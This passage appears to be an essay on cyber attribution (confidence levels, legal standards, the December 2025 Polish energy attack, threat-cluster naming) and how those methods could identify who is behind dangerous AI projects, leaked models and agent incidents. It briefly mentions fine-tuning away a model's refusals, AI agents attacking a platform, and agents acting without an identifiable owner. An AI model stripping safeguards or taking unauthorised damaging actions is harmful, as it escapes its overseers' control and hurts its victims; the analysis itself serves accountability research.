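# Lessons from Cyber Attribution for Attributing Dangerous AI Development

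## What attribution means, and what there is to attribute in AI

Cyber attribution is the practice of working out who carried out a computer intrusion and deciding whether to name them publicly. Security companies, police forces and intelligence agencies all do it, often on the same case but for different reasons. A company mostly wants the intruder out of its network, while a government wants to know whether another government was behind the intrusion. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued that attribution is a matter of degree and that forensic evidence settles only part of it, whereas many specialists had long treated it as a technical puzzle that was either solved or unsolved. Attribution in this sense means identifying who is responsible for an act, with a stated degree of confidence.

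AI now raises similar questions. If a powerful model turns up online with its safeguards removed, an AI program breaks into a company's servers, or satellite images show a huge data centre that nobody has announced, someone will have to work out who is behind it.

### Three levels of one intrusion

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which an intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, but George has hijacked her machine from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. At a recent dinner, the two men did not talk about computers, but Ivan mentioned that activity at a Defense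 Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model divides such an investigation into levels. Technical attribution establishes how the intruder carried out the attack and with which tools and infrastructure. In this case, the investigators find the address of Karen's computer in the logs of the San Francisco machine, then malicious software on her computer that keeps contacting an address in Greece. Operational attribution reconstructs the whole operation and works out what kind of actor could and would have run it. The Greek address has been linked to Chinese and Romanian hackers, and the malware is linked mostly to Chinese hackers. Eight days before the attack, George had asked on a Chinese forum about security at the San Francisco site. Strategic attribution is the judgement about which organisation or government is responsible and why it acted, so that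 leaders can respond.

Lin sorts the same inquiry by the kind of answer given to "Who did it?": a machine (Karen's computer, or the one in Greece), the human operator at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. The two schemes partly overlap. Technical work mostly finds machines, and strategic attribution looks for roughly what Lin means by the responsible party. The schemes differ in how they treat George, the operator. For Lin, naming him is an answer in its own right, and it is the one a prosecutor needs. For Rid and Buchanan, the goal is to identify an organisation or government, and a named person mainly helps to tie an intrusion to one, because hackers don't wear uniforms that show whom they work for.

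Establishing one of these answers does not establish the next. Lin points out that John Doe may own the car that killed a pedestrian without having driven it. Similarly, someone else may have used George's login. Even if George is identified, one could blame Greece, where he sat, or China, whose citizen he is, or the crime group, or Russia. Forensic evidence cannot settle which of them is responsible, because the dispute is partly about what "responsible" means. Lin uses a scale of state involvement from the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey, in which a state may forbid hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or do it with its own forces. Governments have not agreed on where on this scale responsibility begins.

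Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from technical to strategic questions, since the questions get broader and the answers rely more on assumptions. This doesn't always hold. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign, by a group it called APT1, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, find all of Lin's answers in Mandiant's report: the internet addresses of control servers, an operator with the alias "ugly gorilla", and the army itself. But Lin notes that Mandiant was highly confident in the link to the army unit and far less confident about the operators' real names.

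### Confidence levels and standards of proof

Intelligence analysts attach a confidence level to a judgement to show how well the evidence supports it. Under the US guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that the analysts have high-quality information or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence (some agencies write "medium") means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or sufficiently corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

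One report can express different levels of confidence in different judgments. Lin cites an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme in which US agencies had high confidence that Iran halted its weapons work in autumn 2003, moderate confidence that it had not restarted the work by mid-2007, and low confidence that it had probably imported some weapons-usable material.

Confidence differs from likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US agencies, ties likelihood words to percentages: "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence describes how good the basis for such an estimate is, and analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An attribution might therefore read, "Group X very likely carried out the intrusion. We have moderate confidence in this judgement,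 because two of our three sources are indirect."

In practice, US agencies have interpreted confidence levels differently because the US standard never defined them, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University written around 2019 and released in 2024. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some also considered the assumptions behind a judgement or the chance of deception, and most intelligence reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. Two agencies, let alone two governments, may therefore say "high confidence" on the basis of different amounts of evidence.

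The amount of proof needed depends on what someone means to do with the answer. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (Mejia, 2013) sets out the standards that American courts use. A civil court can make a party pay on a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more probable than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" requires a firm belief. A criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is still less than scientific certainty. Mejia, a US Air Force lawyer, concludes that graver consequences call for more confidence. He also separates actor attribution (who did it) from act attribution (how severe the act was and whether it amounts to an armed attack). A government needs both before it can choose a response.

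A criminal charge ranks lower on this scale than a conviction. US prosecutors have to show a grand jury only probable cause. Grindal and colleagues point out that the grand jury meets in private and gives the accused no chance to answer. If the hacker stays abroad, the evidence may never be tested at trial. Still, the charge has to name particular defendants, and prosecutors who hope for a trial need evidence that a court will admit.

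Intelligence judgements are made for national leaders, who weigh evidence differently from a court. A judge or jury should be impartial, and will exclude some evidence if the police gathered it improperly. Lin observes that national leaders are partial by design. They want the decision that best protects the country, they can use whatever the agencies have found, and they often have to act on low or moderate confidence. They ask whether a decision is reasonable given everything they know. Much intelligence would not meet a court's standard, but outsiders often judge leaders by it. After the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 intrusion at Sony Pictures, one security expert objected that the evidence would not stand up in court.

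A legal finding of state responsibility is harder still, because it requires a particular kind of link to the state as well as the facts. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint work by Chinese and European lawyers, sets out the rules. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. On the majority view, "control" means control of the specific operation from start to finish. Funding hackers, giving them tools or sheltering them is not enough, and Ivan's complaint over dinner would fall far short. Investigators could therefore know every fact of Lin's case, and a court could still find that Russia is not legally responsible for the intrusion.

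International law has no single standard of proof. The International Court of Justice has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. Outside court, Chen and colleagues report, the prevailing view is that a harsher response requires stronger proof. The European and Chinese members of the group disagreed about how binding this is. The European members held that the law sets no evidentiary standard outside a tribunal, but that a state retaliates at its own risk, because its retaliation may be unlawful if it has picked the wrong culprit. The Chinese members wanted some minimum threshold, though they conceded that it may be hard to define. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which Lin discusses, the court accepted that a victim state often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls, and allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

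### Terms from AI development

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, but they fit in files that someone can copy. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. For the largest models, many thousands of specialised chips adjust them step by step over weeks or months. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 20,000 H100-equivalents.

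Many developers modify an existing trained model, called a base model, instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can add a skill or remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and it usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the base model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so the developer needs those outputs but not the other model's weights.

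Access matters as much as origin. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which lets them see and record what customers do with it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot then recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines. Either kind of model can drive an agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending email with little supervision.

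### Projects, releases and incidents

The question "Who did it?" means something different for a development project, a released model and an incident that a model caused.

Attributing a project means identifying who is training the model, who owns the chips, who pays and who gives the orders. These can be different parties. A government agency might fund a company that rents computing power from a data-centre operator in a third country. In principle, the evidence lies in chip purchases, construction, electricity use, cloud providers' customer records, and what insiders or intercepted messages reveal. There may be no victim whose logs an investigator can read. Lin describes attribution as a concern that generally arises after a malicious incident, but a covert project, one whose existence, location or owner someone deliberately hides, may harm nobody until it is finished. Rid and Buchanan,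 however, say that intelligence or the political situation can alert analysts to malicious activity before any technical sign appears, even before the activity begins.

People may also know who owns a large data centre but not what runs inside it. The estimate on Iran was similar, since the agencies had no doubt whose programme it was but disagreed about its condition. In such cases, Mejia's act attribution becomes the hard part, because someone has to judge whether the project is dangerous at all.

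Once a model's weights are released, other people can modify and redistribute them. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, another firm fine-tunes it for chemistry, and an anonymous user removes its refusals and uploads the result to a sharing site. Investigators then have to establish separately who trained the model, who modified it and who released it. A model's owner may also be a victim of its release, as when thieves publish a company's weights. Investigators do have the model itself, so they can examine its weights, test its behaviour and compare it with known models to establish its lineage, the chain of models from which it derives. Even a perfect match to the company's original model would not identify the anonymous user, but the sharing site may have records of the account that uploaded it.

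After an incident, investigators first need to find out who was running the model. The victim and the model's vendor each hold half of the evidence, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). The victim sees the harmful actions, the network traffic and the accounts they came from, none of which identifies the vendor or the customer. The vendor has logs tied to customer accounts, but no efficient way to find the relevant session among the many running at once. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the vendor. This became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* acknowledges that human attackers cause the same difficulty. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, there may be no vendor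 with logs to search.

Identifying the operator does not establish who gave the order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings for a cyber operation that an AI system initiates: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. It calls the finding about deployment "operational", a narrower use of the word than Rid and Buchanan's. One finding does not entail another. Its example is China, where a US government advisory identifies an actor but no public record documents the chain of command for offensive operations.

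Lin sets accidents aside because attribution normally becomes a concern once someone suspects foul play, but an AI agent can do damage that its owner did not order, want or foresee. *How to Count AIs* (2026) therefore distinguishes the "thin" problem of identifying which human answers for an agent from the "thick" problem of identifying the AI itself, through a lasting identifier tied to a coherent set of goals. Even the thin problem may have no solution. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that keep operating with no identifiable owner, where the search for a responsible person or company could be futile. Such agents are hard to fit into the law of state responsibility because, as Chen and colleagues observe, attribution under it has traditionally involved looking for a human agent behind the act.

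Attribution matters because any threat to punish or stop dangerous AI development needs an identified target. Lin similarly argues that a victim who cannot tell who is responsible for an intrusion cannot punish anyone, and so struggles to deter the next attack. Even uncertain attribution can help deter attacks, because an attacker who cannot count on staying hidden has a reason to hold back. But in AI the possible culprits include several states, many companies and, once a capable model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware and skill to modify it. A government that blamed the wrong one would punish an innocent party and leave the dangerous project running.

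## From traces to a named culprit in a cyber investigation

An investigation usually starts with something small, such as a file on an office computer that matches known malware. Rid and Buchanan's Q Model is a set of questions that lead from there to a culprit. They chose not to make it a checklist or a flowchart because the analysts they interviewed all said that cases vary too much to follow a fixed order.

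### The questions at each level

At the technical level, forensic specialists ask how the intruders got in, what they looked for, which machines they used and what mistakes they made. One person can rarely answer all these questions. When researchers analyzed Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, some companies studied how it spread, others how its makers controlled it, and others the code that attacked industrial equipment.

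Analysts at the operational level combine these findings with other intelligence and the political background to develop competing hypotheses. They ask what preparation the attack needed, whether it belongs to a longer campaign and whether an insider helped. Stuxnet's makers needed hard-to-get details of the machinery at Iran's Natanz plant, and probably centrifuges of the same type to test the code on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no private group and few governments could have done this, which shortens the list of suspects even if no trace leads to a person.

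Senior analysts and political leaders work at the strategic level, where they ask who is responsible, what the attacker's motive was and how much the damage matters. Intent can be hard to infer from damage. A small power cut, for example, could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger or an accident during reconnaissance. Leaders are also supposed to challenge the conclusion they receive. They can ask for other explanations or, if the stakes are high enough, have a separate team redo the investigation.

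Analysts have to condense their findings for leaders, who cannot use thousands of log entries. More technical detail doesn't necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. Political tips can also guide the forensic team's search, which can spread bias. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that Shia activists in Saudi Arabia carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume, without evidence of any link, that Iran gave the orders, and a minister who reads only the summary may not realize this was an assumption.

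The last decision is what to communicate. Publishing evidence can expose an agency's sources, but it makes the accusation more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis and helps other organisations defend themselves. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Aramco attack in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting them. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers and listed the victims and the dates of thefts, though they released little forensic evidence. Publication can also produce new clues. After the security company Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. That speed was a clue, because a slow shutdown might have suggested a large bureaucracy in which someone had to approve the decision.

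### What the traces show and how they mislead

Malware is most useful for identifying an attacker when few people have the code. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's authors also wrote Duqu, a spying tool, because the two programs shared key components that were not widely available. Common hacking tools reveal much less. Even rare code may identify only the supplier, not the attacker, since some developers equip several groups.

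Attackers often reuse servers and domain names to save effort, which lets investigators connect one intrusion to another. Investigators can learn different things from a server depending on how the attackers got it. A hosting company may have customer records for a rented server, and a server that the attackers own may reveal their location. A hijacked server leads investigators first to an innocent owner, like Karen in Lin's example.

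Working hours can suggest where attackers are. The malware used by the five Chinese officers checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and its operators switched off these checks at lunchtime, at night and at weekends. However, many countries share a time zone, and anyone can work odd hours or alter a timestamp. Language is also easy to fake. Careto's developers used computers with Spanish settings and left Spanish slang in the code, which the Russian researchers at Kaspersky thought very unusual for a non-native speaker. But these clues could have been a false flag, evidence planted to make the operation look like someone else's.

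An intruder's choice of targets can indicate a motive. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, while code that searches for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", as one spying operation's did, suggests a government. But several governments may want the same documents. The first victim may also be only a way to reach another, so an investigator who sees only the first intrusion may misjudge its purpose. In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a company whose login system many businesses used, and someone then reportedly used what was stolen to enter the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

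Operators sometimes reveal their identity through carelessness. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used website registration data to trace the alias "cpyy" to Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, although staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into online personas in general. Knowing who employs a man also doesn't establish whether a particular intrusion was part of his job.

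Informants and intercepted messages can reveal orders and motives, which code rarely does. In 1998 US investigators discovered a long series of intrusions, later called Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. They started with the forensic data, then added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. With this combined evidence, they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the "aperture" of an investigation, and argue that intelligence agencies have a wider one than any company. However, informants can lie, and outsiders usually cannot check secret evidence.

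### Combining clues without counting them twice

Suppose that investigators are sure that either group A or group B carried out an attack. From past cases they think B four times as likely, so the odds on A are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then find a clue, a particular server, that would be five times likelier to turn up if A were responsible than if B were. To update the odds, they multiply by this ratio:

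odds after the clue = odds before it × (chance of the clue if A did it ÷ chance of the clue if B did it)

The odds on A rise to 5 to 4, or about 56%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would multiply the odds by 5 again, raising them to 25 to 4, or about 86%.

Suppose that the second clue is a security company's report that also blames A, but the company relied on the same server. The report adds no evidence, since the server would have led the company to blame A whichever group was responsible. The correct second multiplier is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 56%. Investigators who multiplied by 25 would wrongly move from barely "likely" to "very likely" on the US intelligence scale. If the clues overlap only partly, investigators have to estimate how much more likely the second clue is if A was responsible than if B was, given the first clue.

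Rid and Buchanan distrust this kind of formalisation because they think it can give false precision and hide a lack of insight. They have a point, because nobody can measure that a clue is exactly five times more likely if A did it. But doing the calculation makes an analyst consider whether a clue separates the suspects at all. If both groups often attack power companies, an attack on a power company has a multiplier near 1. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two groups did it, so it fails if the culprit was a third group or if A and B worked together.

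### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures in Poland, attackers struck at least 30 of the country's wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compared the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

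The wind and solar farms' firewalls accepted logins from the internet without a second authentication step. Once inside, the attackers found many industrial devices that still had their default passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also reset the firewalls to factory settings, which slowed the recovery and erased logs that investigators needed.

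Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant had begun by May 2025. Someone had taken an interest in the industrial control systems and stolen the database of user credentials. Intruders were active there again late in the year, and on 29 December they tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on computers across the plant's network. Security software blocked the program, now known as DynoWiper. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both periods of activity. The manufacturing company faced a different wiper, and CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written most of its script. The script had no distinctive features, so the team left it out of the attribution.

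CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, described another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators recovered quickly and customers kept their heat and electricity. Maintenance was under way, so the plant first blamed its contractor's engineers. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and investigated the shutdown as a possible intrusion.

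The investigators traced the activity to an industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. The attackers had damaged it so badly that a laboratory could recover no data from it. The investigators first guessed that the controller had been open to the internet, but records of such devices in Poland ruled this out. They then learned that its SIM card belonged to a private mobile network run by an electricity distributor. They traced the attack back through the mobile operator's logs and found that the attackers had entered a wind farm's network, taken over a mobile router there and crossed the private network to the plant. The attackers had reset that router too, but its older software kept a record of logins. The reconstruction took more than three months.

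### One country, two agencies

Two Russian intelligence services soon became suspects. ESET (2026), the Slovak company whose software had blocked the wiper, initially attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. Researchers commonly identify Sandworm, which caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In a more detailed analysis on 30 January, ESET limited its attribution to the data-wiping part of the operation, because its analysts had not seen how the intruders first got in.

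ESET gave several reasons for linking DynoWiper to Sandworm. Like a wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, DynoWiper skipped certain folders and handled small and large files differently. The attackers distributed it through Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing all the computers in a network, as Sandworm often does. Sandworm had also targeted Polish energy companies before, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. One point against the link was that Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland had mostly been spying, or destruction disguised as ransomware.

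CERT Polska pointed to a different group on the same day. The attackers had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers. Using commercial records of internet traffic, the team found more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. Communication between the devices largely matched Cisco and FBI descriptions of an activity cluster (a set of incidents grouped by shared traces) that Cisco calls Static Tundra and CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. Western governments link it to Centre 16 of the FSB, the Russian security service. CERT Polska thought DynoWiper's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier wipers was too weak to support attributing the attack to Sandworm. The script that distributed DynoWiper used one of Sandworm's techniques but none of its code. The team could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

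I would give CERT Polska's evidence more weight.

Several of ESET's clues barely help distinguish between the two suspects. Both groups have shown interest in energy companies, and any intruder with administrator rights can use Group Policy. The use of a wiper and the lack of other known wiping groups in the EU are largely the same clue, since both rely on Sandworm's reputation for destruction. By that reasoning, analysts would blame Sandworm for any other group's first destructive attack, and this was the first publicly tied to Static Tundra.

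The infrastructure covers more of the operation, from the first break-in to the connections used to deploy the wiper. One hijacked server logged in to several victims' networks and ran DynoWiper directly. But infrastructure can mislead too. A children's programming school in Vladivostok was using another of the attackers' servers, and ESET thinks the school was probably a victim itself. IC3's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint government advisory, warns that many of Centre 16's methods overlap with those of other groups, such as Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to China.

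ESET and CERT Polska may both be right. ESET suggested that another group could have prepared the attack and then worked with Sandworm, and there is a precedent. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* that ESET's researchers believe a Russia-aligned spying group broke into a Ukrainian company in July 2025 and handed its access to Sandworm, which wiped data there in September. In Poland, the shared infrastructure makes a clean handover less likely, though one group could still have supplied the wiper to the other.

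The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, had earlier blamed "groups directly linked to the Russian services", according to Resilience Media, without specifying which service. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, published on 13 July 2026, the UK government joined EU member states in attributing the attack to Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* likewise accused Centre 16 of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that the UK uses the names Berserk Bear and Static Tundra, among others, for Centre 16, so the governments' attribution matched the cluster that CERT Polska had identified. The UK also sanctioned GRU officers that day, but for directing the GRU's own operations.

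Neither statement gave evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments had intercepted orders from Centre 16 or relied on CERT Polska's infrastructure analysis. Intercepted orders would make their accusation a strong new clue, but if they relied on CERT Polska's analysis, counting the accusation separately would repeat the double-counting error. CERT Polska's August analysis doesn't help, because it contains no attribution. It shows how the attackers moved from a wind farm to the smaller plant, which either agency could have done.

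The same caution applies to the case for Sandworm. In *ELECTRUM*, the industrial security company Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to the group of that name, which others track as Sandworm. If Dragos relied on the same resemblance between wipers as ESET did, its agreement adds little evidence. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of intrusions, still recorded both attributions at the end of July.

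Everyone in this dispute blames groups tied to Russia. Russia routinely denies such accusations, according to CyberScoop's *Europe strikes out against Russia’s Turla over espionage, ‘destructive attacks’* (2026). An analyst can reasonably be surer of the country than of the agency. One who gives the FSB a 60% chance, the GRU 35% and everyone else 5% is 95% sure that a Russian service did it. The broader answer is also the more certain one in Mandiant's report on APT1.

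Which agency was responsible hardly affects Russia's legal responsibility, since both are state organs, but it matters for judging future risk. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Kyiv Independent, in *Russia forged new cyber weapons to attack Ukraine. Now they're going international*, that Centre 16 had spent 12 years getting into critical infrastructure around the world without, as far as he knew, breaking anything. If Centre 16 has now started causing damage, all of that access is more dangerous than it seemed.

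### Is attribution what states make of it?

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution "is what states make of it". They mean that the result depends on how much time, money and political capital a government invests, and that governments decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Intrusions that cause serious damage attract more investigators, while a company or agency might not pursue one that looks harmless.

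Much of this fits the Polish case. CERT Polska could spend three months on one small plant because the attack was serious. The team had tied the infrastructure to Static Tundra by the end of January, but the UK and EU waited until July to name Centre 16. Whatever caused the delay, governments chose when to accuse and how much to reveal.

The thesis understates what companies contribute. Almost all the evidence in Rid and Buchanan's own article comes from company reports. In Poland, ESET's software caught the wiper, a mobile operator supplied essential logs, and CERT Polska compared its findings with Cisco's earlier work. Rid and Buchanan also argue that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. ESET and Dragos reached only medium or moderate confidence in the Polish case, but the governments didn't publish their evidence or a confidence level, so the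 case doesn't show that the governments knew more than the companies.

The slogan is more accurate as a description of how hard states look, when they consider the evidence sufficient and what they announce. Taken literally, it is wrong, because a government can choose whom to accuse, but its choice doesn't change who broke into the plant, and independent analysts don't have to agree with an official accusation.

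### Applying the levels to AI

Investigators could divide an inquiry into an AI project or release in the same way. Machine-learning engineers would examine the model and any records of its training or upload. Operational analysts would ask what chips, data and staff the work required, and who had them. The reasoning that narrowed the suspects for Stuxnet would also work for a very large base model, because few organisations can train one, but it would help little with a cheap fine-tune. At the strategic level, investigators would ask who ordered, paid for or permitted the work. Keeping the levels separate also lets investigators be more confident about where a leaked model came from than about who leaked it.

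Code may become less useful as a trace if developers let AI models write most of it, as the attackers apparently did with the second Polish wiper, because it will contain fewer personal habits for an investigator to recognise. Investigators may also struggle to get resources. Rid and Buchanan observe that a lack of visible damage can end an inquiry before it properly starts, and a dangerous AI project may not have damaged anything yet.

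The levels fit worst when several parties share responsibility, such as a company that published a model's weights, a state that funded the company and a user who removed the safeguards. Calculating the odds that the company rather than the user was responsible makes no sense if both contributed. Investigators would do better to keep a separate list of suspects for each role. Separate lists would also make the Polish dispute clearer, since the people who broke in, wrote the wiper and ran it may not all have worked for the same agency.

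Investigators would find it especially hard to establish that a state had tolerated a dangerous project, because the technical traces could be the same whether the government knew about it or not.

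## Tracking unknown actors before naming them

Investigators often see that two intrusions are linked long before they know who carried out either. An activity cluster lets them record that link without naming a culprit. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that exposed APT1, labels such clusters "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number.

### How a cluster grows

Analysts create a UNC label when they cannot confidently link new activity to an existing group, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*. Google's threat intelligence group created 661 of these labels in 2025 and now tracks more than 5,000.

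Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, usually wants at least two related events before it opens a cluster, and its analysts have to explain why the link is more than coincidence. In one of its examples, a bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file, another financial firm reports an infection with the same file, and a blog post ties the file to a suspected phishing campaign. These links are enough to open a cluster, even though nobody knows who sent the email.

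A shared trace means more if few other attackers leave it. Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, described how Mandiant's software, then run under the name FireEye, builds this in. Within a topic such as malware, it scores each trace as follows:

weight = share of the cluster's recorded traces × ln(number of all clusters ÷ number of clusters with this trace)

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters, of which five use a certain custom backdoor and 500 use a popular hacking tool. The natural logarithms of 1,000/5 and 1,000/500 are about 5.3 and 0.7, so for a cluster that used both equally often, the backdoor counts more than seven times as much. The software then compares clusters topic by topic and combines the results into one similarity score. Mandiant had too few verified matches to work out how much each topic should count, so it split the records of well-known groups into thousands of artificial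 clusters and tested which settings correctly matched pieces of the same group. Analysts use the score to find possible mergers, but they decide whether to merge the clusters.

Attack methods are often too common to distinguish one group from another. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) looked for behaviours that only one group uses. Even after it added exploited vulnerabilities and extra techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups had no unique behaviour. An analyst who clusters by methods alone will therefore tend to merge unrelated groups.

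Bad mergers are hard to undo once other people rely on them. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) gives the example of "Winnti", a name that lost most of its meaning as different companies attached it to different activity. Mandiant sometimes keeps clusters apart even when they share victims. In early 2025 the cluster UNC6040 stole data by tricking employees over the phone, and the victims later received extortion notes. Because the notes came long after the thefts, Google tracks the extortion separately, as UNC6240. Even a single intrusion can involve two actors, since some intruders now hand access to a partner in under 30 seconds. Unit 42 treats a sudden change of methods or targets as a sign that a cluster may contain more than one actor and need splitting.

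Naming a group requires more evidence than tracking a cluster. Unit 42 first turns a cluster into a "temporary threat group" once its analysts are confident that a single actor is behind it, normally after watching it for at least six months. A permanent name requires high confidence, several reliable sources and multiple pieces of evidence about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. Mandiant promotes a UNC cluster when it understands how the group operates in each phase of an attack and has tied it to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. Both companies have written down their thresholds, but analysts still have to judge whether a case meets them.

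The best-known example is the intruder who reached many SolarWinds customers in 2020 by tampering with the company's software updates. Mandiant published what it knew under the label UNC2452. Recorded Future (2020), another security company, described the attribution as messy: the security firm Volexity called the intruder "Dark Halo" and said it was the same as UNC2452, FireEye had not confirmed this, and unnamed officials were telling the *Washington Post* that it was APT29, a known Russian group. The US and UK governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29 until about a year later, according to a May 2022 note added to *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021).

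Collier and Ronis attribute the delay to Mandiant's insistence on verifying the link with its own data. Because of that check, the merger is better evidence of the link than a quick agreement with the governments would have been. During the delay, defenders could use what Mandiant had published about UNC2452. Google also grades links that fall short of a merger. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* defines "confirmed" as full confidence, "suspected" as moderate or high confidence, and "possible" as low confidence, for example because the link rests on a single overlap.

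### One group, many names

APT29 has at least half a dozen other names. CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, and Zettl-Schabath, Bund and colleagues also list Cloaked Ursa (Palo Alto Networks), Fritillary (Symantec) and the Dukes (Kaspersky and others).

Marketing explains some of this, since a memorable name advertises the company that coined it. But companies also see different victims and so define groups differently. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue warns that one organisation's definition of a group may only partly overlap with another's. Google, for example, does not currently consider UNC5221 and Microsoft's Silk Typhoon to be the same actor, though people have often treated them as one. Anyone who swaps such names may blame a group for incidents that the company tracking it never attributed to it.

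On 2 June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft announced a shared list of aliases for threat groups. They had already matched their names for more than 80 groups; for instance, Microsoft's Secret Blizzard is CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear. Each company kept its own names, and Microsoft ruled out a single standard in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*. Joe Slowik of the data company Dataminr told CyberScoop, in *CrowdStrike, Microsoft aim to eliminate confusion in threat group attribution*, that the list was "not useless, but it's not revolutionary either". He said that analysts at different companies often agree in private, but that the agreement gets lost in published reports.

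Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* went much further, calling for one public taxonomy that belongs to no vendor and uses plain names instead of cartoonish animal names. As precedents, it cited NATO's standard names for aircraft and medicine's standard codes for diseases. It also noted that the names Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound closely related, although Salt Typhoon spies on telecommunications companies and Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt infrastructure.

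The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks because two security companies may disagree about which intrusions belong together, whereas allies can agree that they are looking at the same plane. A common name would not resolve the companies' disagreement. In Just Security's own example, newspapers blamed "Scattered Spider" when hackers crippled a British retailer, but nobody yet knew whether that group was responsible. Plain names would work well for a group that governments have firmly identified, such as a Russian military unit, but most of Google's 5,000 clusters have not been identified this way.

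### Names that contain a country

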